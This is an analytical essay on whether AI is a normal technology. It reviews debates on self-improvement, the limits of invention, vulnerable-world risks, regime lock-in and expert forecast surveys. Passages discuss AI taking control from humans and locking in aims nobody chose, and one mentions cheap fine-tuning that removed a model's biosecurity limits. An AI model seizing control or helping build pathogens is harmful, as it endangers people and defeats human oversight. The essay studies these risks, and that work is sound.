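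Resilience has a serious weakness as a defence against existential catastrophe, because humanity could not recover from extinction. In computer security, defenders learned from successful attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was painful, with 15-year-olds able to bring down major shopping sites, but the sites came back. Measures such as DNA screening are more relevant because they could stop a disaster before it starts. They require governments to spend money and coordinate many agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan say the American government has not been good at.

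### What would count as a discontinuity

Narayanan defended the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. He said it holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" that makes AI's future effects look very different from its past ones. He named recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as one possible cause.

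Narayanan and Kapoor had already given a more definite test in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk magazine, 2025). They wrote it with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. The article defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Such a system could learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade.

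Narayanan doesn't expect self-improvement to bring this about, for three reasons.

1. The term covers very different achievements. A company might let a model try thousands of small changes to its own design and keep the ones that work, which Narayanan regards as a grander version of an old technique. Replacing the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI would be much harder.
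2. Self-improvement works best on things a computer can score, such as speed. Nobody has a clear test for creativity, so a system can't easily train itself to be more creative.
3. Many limits lie outside the machine. Clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years, and chaos makes it impossible to forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, however clever the forecaster.

The second reason looks weaker now than it did in July, when Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" of science, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow fields. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A computer can check a proof, so the result still fits his distinction between what machines can and can't score. But mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis since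 1859, so finding a proof surely took creativity, and it seems that a model can learn some creativity from training that checks only its final answers.

The third reason is the strongest, though physical tests delay some inventions much more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

### The critics

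The most direct objection is that slow change can still be a complete break with the past. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be entirely right that AI will spread slowly, but says slow adoption is a fact about institutions and shows little about AI itself. The history of farming supports her, since farming took thousands of years to spread and hardly anyone would call it continuous with hunting and gathering.

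She also objects to comparing AI with people who use AI, because any improvement in the machine then counts as an improvement in the people. In chess, for example, the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, then argued for years that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone. By her account, the human had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chess rewards sheer computation and that few real tasks do. The dispute can be tested one task at a time. They predict, for example, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections.

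Another objection is that AI may remove the barriers to its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this as a central dispute among forecasters. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but a capable enough AI system could study how a firm works, write the software that connects it to the firm's records, and learn the job as it goes. Competition would push firms to allow this. Others expect regulators, liability and the slow work of changing an organisation to delay adoption however capable the system is.

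Both sides seem right about different barriers. AI can do much of the technical work of fitting itself into a firm, but it can't license itself to practise medicine or decide who is liable for its mistakes. New firms could avoid some of the remaining delay by building around AI from the start, as the new factories of the 1920s did with electric motors, but they would still need licences.

Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, thinks the disagreement is really about whether AI will improve itself. He expects it to do so within 2 to 10 years, and says the resulting models would make arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. Whether he is right depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next, which the available estimates don't settle.

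The philosopher Dan Williams comes closest to a position between the two camps. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) calls himself a responsible sceptic, someone who accepts that AI is advancing fast but doubts that superintelligence will soon transform the world. He concedes that the best sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence less powerful and social change more gradual than believers expect, but not that AI is heading in a different direction. He finds none of these arguments decisive, so he thinks governments should take seriously the possibility that the believers are right.

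If the sceptics are right only about speed, humans might hand over or lose control to AI in 2060 instead of 2030. Thirty more years to prepare could greatly reduce the danger, but the delay wouldn't make AI just one more in a series of world-changing inventions.

### What adoption figures show

The two camps also disagree about how fast people are adopting AI today. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a survey in which 39.4% of American adults under 65 used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. That is nearly double the rate for personal computers after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that computers were expensive while chatbots are free to try, and that most people used AI rarely. In 2024 it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week when averaged over all workers.

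Later surveys show continued growth, but their estimates of AI use depend on the question asked. Anthropic reports that 40% of American employees use AI at work, up from 20% in 2023. When the Pew Research Center asked workers in late 2025 whether AI does at least some of their work, 21% said yes, up from 16% a year earlier. oliviahelens says such surveys may understate use because they miss AI that companies build into their own systems.

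One of Narayanan and Kapoor's best examples of slow adoption also supports their critics. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to such a model automatically, and use of these models rose dramatically without people having to change their habits.

Broader economic figures look normal so far. In May, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) pointed out that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5% and the number of radiologists was still rising. But these figures hardly help decide between the two views, because both predict them. In the joint statement, the *AI 2027* team agrees that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that daily life in early 2029 will probably look much as it did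 in 2025.

The statement was less accurate about capabilities. All five authors expected that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks too cautious for mathematics. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, also has an uneven record. Narayanan and Kapoor call his 2021 predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about its social effects mostly were not. People who forecast AI's capabilities may have no special skill at forecasting how society will use it.

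A difference should appear sooner in software, because programmers adopted AI early. In his keynote, Narayanan said that engineers who had adopted coding agents over the past year were finding they had no less work. He relied partly on engineers' blog posts, which are weaker evidence than a count of finished software would be.

His explanation is that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If coding takes 30 days of a 90-day project and AI makes it three times as fast, the coding takes 10 days and the whole project takes 70, so the same team can finish about 29% more projects a year.

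Coding's one-third share of the project time is only a rough estimate, but if coding took no time, the project would still take 60 days, so the team could finish at most 50% more projects. If releases per engineer rise well beyond that, AI must also be speeding up deciding and delivering, which Narayanan says it isn't doing yet.

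## Asking what would be left to invent after AI

If machines take over invention, it still matters how much is left for them to invent. The completion reading is that they soon run out of large inventions, and the lock-in reading is that they keep inventing but nothing they produce changes who runs the world. Both claims are about technologies that don't exist yet, so the evidence is thinner than it is for steam engines or coding agents, and comes mostly from physics, models of research and arguments about politics.

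### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) conjectured that unless research effectively stops, humanity will eventually gain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Crossing an ocean in a few hours is a capability, and an airliner is one possible way to get it. So the conjecture could be true even if nobody ever builds most of the machines that physics allows.

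The conjecture could be false if some capability is possible in principle but too hard to reach with any amount of effort, or if people could develop a technology but never did, even though research in general continued. The reasoning behind the conjecture is that better instruments and understanding eventually make neglected routes easy. For example, a large team took about a year to sequence the first bacterial genome in the 1990s, and a student can now sequence one in a day or so.

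In later work, Bostrom calls the end of this process "technological maturity", a state in which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. The conjecture would be true whether maturity came in 2050 or in a million years. Even if the list of important capabilities is short, maturity will come soon after AI only if machines reach the end of the list in every field, including those that depend on slow experiments or huge construction projects. It also depends on nothing stopping the research first, such as a war, a ban or a ruler who likes things as they are.

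### Candidates for a later world-changing technology

Some of the items on that list are already known. Bostrom recommends identifying them through what the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses simulation and established physics to work out what a machine could do before anyone can build it. The method can show that a machine would break no physical law, but it is much less useful for estimating what the machine would cost or whether there is a practical way to develop it from today's tools.

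Drexler's candidate is molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing. Machines would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into place, so in principle one device could make computer chips, medicines or copies of itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that some version must be possible, because living cells already contain molecular machines that read genetic code and assemble proteins.

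But cells don't prove that Drexler's machines are possible, because cells work in water with a limited set of building blocks, whereas he proposed rigid machines that could make almost any stable structure. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected that the machines' "fingers" would be too fat to place single atoms and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, so the dispute is still about designs.

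Engineered organisms are much closer to existing technology, since biologists have already made bacteria with synthetic genomes. The most alarming possibility is mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but life mostly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) writes in *ASI existential risk* that some scientists believe immune systems would fail to recognise such bacteria, which could spread unchecked and cause a mass extinction. He reports that many of the researchers working towards mirror life published a joint warning and gave up the work.

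Brain emulation would mean simulating a particular brain in enough detail that the simulation thinks and behaves as the brain does. The difficulty is getting the right data, not storing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a human brain would fit into about 100 terabytes, or a handful of large hard drives, at one byte for each connection between neurons. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map leaves out much of what determines how each connection behaves. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986, and decades later, simulations based on that map still reproduced only some of what the worm does. If emulation did work, it would make the handover reading less clear, because an emulated scientist would be a machine with a human mind.

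Physics seems to allow space settlement. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes, about one for each galaxy within reach, to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute's worth of the Sun's output. That is only the minimum energy, and it leaves out how to capture the energy, how to slow the probes down, and how a kilogram of machinery could build an industry at its destination. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that defenders could destroy fast-moving attackers with clouds of dust, and dust would be just as dangerous to settlers. After nearly fifty years, the most distant spacecraft, Voyager 1, is about one light-day away, while the nearest star beyond the Sun is over four light-years away.

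Industry inside the solar system would be easier. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* describes a scenario in which 10,000 robots land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and build copies of themselves. Their number doubles every year for ten years and then every six months, which makes 30 doublings and about ten trillion robots by 2075. The arithmetic is correct, but the robots would have to make all their parts on Ceres, including computer chips, which on Earth need suppliers in many countries. Asteroid industry would be a new technology if we count technologies by their effects, but it would be part of AI if we follow the essay in treating AI, robots and new materials as one bundle.

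None of these candidates looks physically impossible, and any of them might change the world as much as electricity did. The list is surely incomplete too, since hardly anyone writing such a list in 1900 would have included nuclear weapons or antibiotics. It therefore seems very likely that major inventions will remain to be made when AI overtakes people, so completion depends on how fast AI works afterwards.

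### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the most detailed case that technology will advance quickly. They think that once AI matches human researchers, it will probably produce as much technological progress in less than ten years as the past century did.

Their model resembles the one for AI research but covers technology as a whole. If *T* is the level of technology and *R* is research effort, the growth rate of *T* is proportional to *R*⁰·⁷⁵ × *T*⁻²·⁴. As in the AI research model, the exponents account for two things that slow progress, which are duplicated work and ideas getting harder to find. At present, research effort grows by about 4% a year and technology by about 1.25%.

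Fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take about 600 times today's research effort by the end of the decade. For technology to advance ten times as fast, research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5⁰·⁷⁵ is 10. It must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because ideas now get harder to find ten times as fast. Ten years of that growth is a 29-fold increase, and 21.5 × 29 is roughly 620. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years, which in the model yields more than 300 years of progress.

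The result depends heavily on the formula. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a formula in which progress rises only with the logarithm of effort, because some experiments have to wait for others to finish. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that the case is no longer clear. Their main answer to slow experiments is that AI could plan each one extremely carefully, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations. They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

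They also average progress across fields, so their decade of progress could include none in medicine if mathematics, computer science and computational biology moved fast enough. Averaging is reasonable for a claim about upheaval, but invention is complete only when even the slowest important field has finished.

Narayanan doubts that more research output means more progress. He says individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He expects AI to make this worse because researchers who consult similar models will have similar ideas. If he is right, AI might speed up work on fashionable subjects and leave other capabilities undiscovered for a long time, which is one way Bostrom's conjecture could fail.

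Even without these objections, a century of progress in a decade would leave technology far from complete. A century of growth at 1.25% a year multiplies productivity by only about 3.5. Nobody knows how far off technological maturity is, but if it means a million times today's productivity, reaching it would take about 1,100 years at 1.25% a year, and still more than a century at ten times that rate. Energy gives a rough idea of how much room is left for growth. Humanity produces about 0.01% as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight, and the Earth receives about one two-billionth of what the Sun gives off. So if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, AI would probably bring a decades-long burst of world-changing technologies, which counts against AI being the last one.

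They worry that people would have to decide what to do about so many inventions at once. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in a single decade. The first test of an atomic bomb would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. People would have as little time to think as if they had lived through the actual century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

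Governments might then face new weapons, attempted coups with automated armies, races to claim the resources of space, and arguments over whether digital minds have rights, all within a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the common view that everything depends on whether AI has the right aims. AI with good aims could help with many of these problems, but some would arise before it was capable enough to help. Others need agreements that can only be made beforehand. Countries might agree to share power, for instance, while none knows which will end up most powerful.

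### Drawing balls from an urn

More inventions also mean more chances that one of them is ruinous. *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls without finding a black one, but they can't know whether one remains in the urn, and they can't uninvent a technology.

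Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has left its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world in which police can't reliably stop individuals, no authority can reliably stop states, and at least a few people are willing to cause mass destruction. His examples of dangerous technologies include biology tools that let almost anyone with basic training kill millions, weapons that give a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first, and profitable industrial processes with disastrous side effects. He counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, so the hypothesis could be true without implying an existential catastrophe.

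Suppose, though, that "ruin" does mean an existential catastrophe, and that each large invention has an independent 0.2% chance of causing one. The chance of surviving 50 inventions is 0.998⁵⁰, or 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance of ruin. If AI makes 250 inventions possible in the same period, the chance of ruin rises to 39%. If defences halve the danger of each invention, the chance of ruin falls to 22%. Defences would have to cut the danger of each invention to a fifth of its original level to bring the chance of ruin back to 9.5%.

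These figures hold only if each invention's risk is independent of the others. But the 0.2% might reflect doubt about what kind of urn we have. Perhaps there is a 90% chance that no invention is ruinous and a 10% chance that each one carries a 2% risk. The average is still 0.2%, but the total risk across many inventions is very different.

| | Every invention carries a separate 0.2% risk | 10% chance that every invention carries a 2% risk |
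| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 inventions | 9.5% | 6.4% |
| 250 inventions | 39% | 9.9% |
| 250 inventions, with defences that halve the danger | 22% | 9.2% |

In the right-hand column, extra inventions add little risk, because most of the risk comes from the chance that the urn is dangerous at all. Halving the danger of each invention also hardly helps, since 250 draws from a dangerous urn would still almost certainly be fatal. The truth is probably in between, because only some dangers share a cause.

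The example also assumes that AI increases the number of inventions. If AI only brings forward inventions that people would have made anyway, the total risk stays the same unless speed changes how well people handle each one. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, but ten times the yearly risk for a tenth of the time adds up to about the same total. The total risk depends on whether the defences against each invention are ready when it arrives, and faster invention probably makes that less likely.

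A civilisation that had made every important invention would at least no longer risk inventing something unexpectedly dangerous, although it would still have to live with the dangerous technologies it already had.

### Danger from obedient AI

Nielsen applies the urn metaphor to AI. He argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, whether or not AI escaped control. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one yet. If one exists, AI that speeds up science might find it in years instead of centuries, and make it available to people who could never have found it themselves.

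On this view, making one AI system safe doesn't remove the danger, because someone else can build or modify another. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made a freely available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen also thinks militaries and some open-source developers will want models without limits on what they reveal. He concludes that much work on alignment, the effort to give AI the aims its developers intend, speeds the arrival of dangerous abilities without making the world better able to withstand them.

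Nielsen's main example of who might use such a recipe is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. Its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse. The police reportedly found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, but the cult's attacks killed only dozens. He fears that superintelligence would supply the competence such groups lack. The case is also somewhat reassuring, because even a rich group with chemists and years to prepare fell far short of its aim. AI advice could correct errors in a recipe, but the group would still have to obtain materials, avoid the police and do the laboratory work, at least until robots could do it.

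An intelligence explosion isn't necessary for any of this. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, published in November, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) says that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether AI will soon improve itself, and whether developers should slow down to prevent an explosion. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion to have. He reports, for example, that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found AI progress speeding up while each unit of progress became more expensive.

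The danger that worries Smith most, pathogens designed with AI, would exist with or without an intelligence explosion. In *AI biosecurity*, Smith and Naam (2026) discuss these pathogens, which Smith calls the most pressing issue facing the species. He says natural viruses kill people by accident as they reproduce, but someone with AI's help could design one to kill. An intelligence explosion would leave defenders less time.

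AI speeds up defences too. This is the best reply to both Nielsen and Smith, and Nielsen himself calls it the best sceptical response. Societies have usually let people innovate and then dealt with the problems as they appeared, as they did with the ozone hole. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems that detect new pathogens early. All of these can work before anyone has identified the pathogen, which partly makes up for the time vaccines take.

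Nielsen answers that this strategy works only if capabilities improve slowly enough for institutions to adapt. His example is Admiral William Leahy, who assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. But the story shows only that an expert failed to foresee the bomb. Governments then had decades to build treaties and habits of restraint, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A cheap weapon that spread within months would be a harder case for defenders, because institutions would have no time to adapt.

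Defensive inventions can also be dangerous. If one country developed a reliable missile shield, it could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that its rivals might attack before the shield was ready. So AI could speed up the development of defences and still leave the world less stable.

Bostrom says that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that people often defend political liberty by saying it promotes technological progress, so if progress becomes very dangerous, that defence becomes an argument against liberty. A world government strong enough to stop every dangerous experiment might also be strong enough to make itself permanent.

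### Whether AI could make a regime permanent

Every past regime has been open to change. Rulers die, their successors want different things, officials and soldiers defect, and foreign powers invade. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could remove most of these causes of change. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the paper the best extended discussion of the subject.

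Their argument starts from the fact that computers can copy information exactly. A regime could record its aims in great detail, for instance as an AI system that understood and shared them. It could keep copies in many places and check them against one another, so that neither decay nor a local disaster would change the record. The AI systems doing the regime's work would not age, and if one began to drift from the original aims, the others could reset it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such a regime and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

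A dictator could use the same methods. At present even a tyrant depends on officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that loyal robots and AI administrators would remove that dependence, while AI surveillance would find dissenters before they could organise. Lock-in could also happen by agreement, if two countries had AI systems enforce a treaty that they could not cancel even if both came to regret it. Settling other star systems could make lock-in harder to undo, because the distance between stars might make a settled system easy to defend.

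The claim about millions of years requires a very low risk of collapse. A terrible regime with a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling each year would have an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years, which would be effectively permanent for the people living under it. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to stay below about 1 in 1.4 million. No institution in history has shown reliability on that scale, so the case for the claim rests entirely on the difference between digital systems and people.

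Preserving aims is also easier than applying them to new circumstances. Priests and judges have preserved the words of scriptures and constitutions for centuries while changing their minds about what those words require. A regime that never updated its AI systems would have to trust them in situations their designers had never imagined. If it did update them, each update could change their aims. An AI that understood the regime's founders well might apply their aims to new situations better than any court could, but that assumes people can reliably give AI the aims they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do for superintelligence. If they can't, AI might still lock in a future, but with aims that no human chose.

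In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill lists other developments that might lock in the long-term future, such as the first immortal beings and people's ability to redesign their own minds. He thinks several are fairly likely within our lifetimes but isn't confident they will happen. He is arguing against the view that, if humanity survives, nobody can predictably improve the future that follows.

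The completion conjecture raises a further objection to lock-in. As long as important inventions remain, one of them might let a rebel or a rival overthrow the regime, and the regime can't prepare for a weapon it hasn't imagined. It would be much safer at technological maturity, when nobody could surprise it with a new invention. Until then, its rulers would have a strong reason to control research or stop it. If they succeeded, AI might be the last world-changing technology because they had prevented anyone from developing another.

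## Reading forecasts of how large AI's effect will be

Arguments about what will be left to invent after AI concern technologies that nobody has built, so they rely heavily on judgement. Several groups have collected such judgements as numbers by asking specialists, and people with a good record at forecasting, how large AI's effect will be or how likely AI is to kill everyone.

### Silver's scale

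The forecaster Nate Silver introduced the technological Richter scale in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, Silver explains that the scale is logarithmic, like the one for earthquakes, so a 7 is ten times as powerful as a 6. Larger events are also rarer on both scales, with 6s happening about ten times as often as 7s. The lowest levels are for ideas that hardly spread beyond their inventor, and a 5 is a product that matters in its category, such as a leading brand of windscreen wipers.

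| Level | Rough meaning | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Technology of the year | Post-it notes, the video recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars, the internet |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | Start of a new epoch | The rise of humans, AI taking the dominant position from humans |

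The scale has no unit, so placing a technology on it is a matter of opinion. Silver puts the microwave oven at 6 and the blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, in the 7s. When Mowshowitz polled his readers, the blockchain lost heavily to several technologies that Silver puts in the 6s.

Level 10 also includes both AI that takes control from humans and other kinds of technological singularity, some of which might go very well, so an 11% chance of level 10 is not an 11% chance of catastrophe. In a separate chart, Silver divides level 10 evenly between very good and very bad outcomes. Mowshowitz agrees that an outcome in between is unlikely, but thinks a very bad outcome is more likely than a very good one.

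The mixing starts below level 10. Silver ranks nuclear weapons as a 9 mainly because they could have destroyed humanity. If a fairly weak AI system helped someone make a pathogen that killed everyone, it would have to count as a 10, even if it had invented nothing else.

### The expert panel

The largest set of forecasts on this scale comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts whom the institute surveys about once a month. Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology, co-wrote the paper. According to the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has 119 members who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta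 or Nvidia.

The institute puts the same questions to 60 "superforecasters", who did exceptionally well in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, and to about 1,400 members of the American public. The typical expert spends 44 minutes on a survey. The institute found that experts disagree within each profession but that the professions hardly differ from one another, even though people often assume that economists are sceptical about AI and industry staff are enthusiastic.

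In the first survey, in summer 2025, respondents assigned probabilities totalling 100% to levels 5 to 10 of AI's effect on society by the end of 2040. The experts gave a 63% chance to level 8 or above and 32% to level 9 or above. The Forecasting Research Institute asked again between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

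| | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 | Mean level in 2025 | Mean level in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 35% | 24% | 11% | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 34% | 23% | 8.5% | 7.50 | 7.89 |

The means include only people who answered both times. The public's mean hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. About three quarters of respondents stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The most common view among superforecasters changed from AI probably being a technology of the decade in 2025 to AI probably being a technology of the century in 2026.

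The panel's examples for level 9 include agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, so a forecast of level 9 or above is roughly a forecast of transformative AI. The experts now give that a 35% chance by 2040. The heads of AI companies expect more. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said AI will be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, which would be level 10, since each level is ten times the one below.

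The experts think AI is more likely to be a 9 or a 10 than the historical record would suggest. Under Silver's rule, 8s are ten times as common as 9s and a hundred times as common as 10s, so a technology chosen at random from these three levels has a 90% chance of being an 8, a 9% chance of being a 9 and a 1% chance of being a 10. The experts' answers, scaled to add up to 100%, are 50%, 34% and 16%, so they evidently don't treat AI as a random draw from the great inventions. One of them wrote that AI is unique because it "both augments human intelligence and will eventually surpass it". That may be a good reason to expect a larger effect, but it makes the forecasts depend on a claim about how AI works.

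If each step on the scale really is tenfold, the experts' forecasts imply an average effect nearly 14 times that of electricity, even though their mean level of 8.06 is close to electricity's level of 8. Counting the effect of a level 8 technology as 1, level 8 contributes 0.35 to the average, level 9 contributes 2.4 and level 10 contributes 11. Four fifths of the total therefore comes from the 11% chance of a 10, and respondents probably have the least evidence on which to base that figure.

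The institute told respondents that it would not resolve the question because it is "inherently subjective", so their forecasts will never be scored for accuracy. It offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead.

The experts give level 9 in 2040 more than twice the chance of level 10. Mowshowitz would object to this. He finds it hard to imagine AI reaching a 9 without reaching a 10 soon afterwards, because AI that changed the world as much as farming did would probably be able to help build superintelligence. Both could be right if AI is at level 9 in 2040 and at level 10 ten years later.

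### A mistake in the wording

Some early reports of the panel's results misreported the answers to another question in the first survey, though the error did not affect the Richter-scale figures. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid version, AI writes prize-worthy novels, beats every freelance software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. But the survey had asked experts to estimate the percentage of panellists who would, in December 2030, choose each description as the best match.

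A percentage of votes can be very different from a probability. Suppose one forecaster is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway, because people always disagree. She answers 23%, although she sees no chance that most of them will call it rapid. Another forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that the whole panel would call them rapid, and that otherwise nobody would. He also answers 23% if he averages the two cases, but 0% if he gives the likelier one. Readers can't tell from such answers what the forecasters believed.

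Readers pointed this out in comments on the announcement, and the institute corrected the wording in both the announcement and the paper. The institute now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid description.

A second problem is that respondents could not choose "none of these". Even in the slow description, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Someone who expected AI to stall completely in 2025 would still have had to pick the slow description as the best match. So the 28% includes any votes that respondents expected for progress slower than it describes.

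The error doesn't affect the Richter-scale question, because respondents were asked directly for probabilities. In 2026 the institute also phrased a question about AGI more carefully, asking for the chance that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

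The median expert put this at 80%. If it happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, well below the 35% for level 9 or above by 2040. Part of the gap may come from comparing medians with averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. If that doesn't explain the whole gap, some experts must expect AI to rival the Industrial Revolution before it can do most office work as well as a very good professional.

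### Danger and growth in later surveys

In its next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for slow and for rapid progress up to 2030.

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
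| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15% by 2100, so they attributed most of the danger this century to AI. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act.

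These figures could overstate or understate existential risk. Humanity could recover from the death of 10% of its members, so some of these catastrophes would not be existential. But AI could also take permanent control without killing anyone, which the question does not cover. Another question in the same survey, about authoritarian government, comes a little closer to lock-in. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. But countries have recovered from authoritarian rule before, and the experts were not asked whether these would.

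The latest published survey, from June and July 2026, covered AI's benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. An economy growing at 5% doubles every 14 years. The experts give a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Growth of 10% is half the rate that Nordhaus would call a singularity.

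This is surprisingly modest, because in the rapid scenario AI matches or surpasses the best human minds by the end of 2030, so the world would have had such AI for twenty years by 2050. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would fit a century of technological progress into a decade. The experts also expect tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to still kill 500,000 people a year in this scenario, down from about 2.5 million in 2023.

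Many respondents explained their caution by writing that poverty and weak health systems keep these death rates high, and that new treatments would do little about either. An earlier panellist made the same argument about the whole economy, saying that it probably contains thousands of bottlenecks that will become visible only once everything around them speeds up. But the median alone can't show whether respondents expected slow diffusion for reasons like these or nudged today's growth rate upwards without working out what a world full of machine researchers would be like.

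### The extinction tournament

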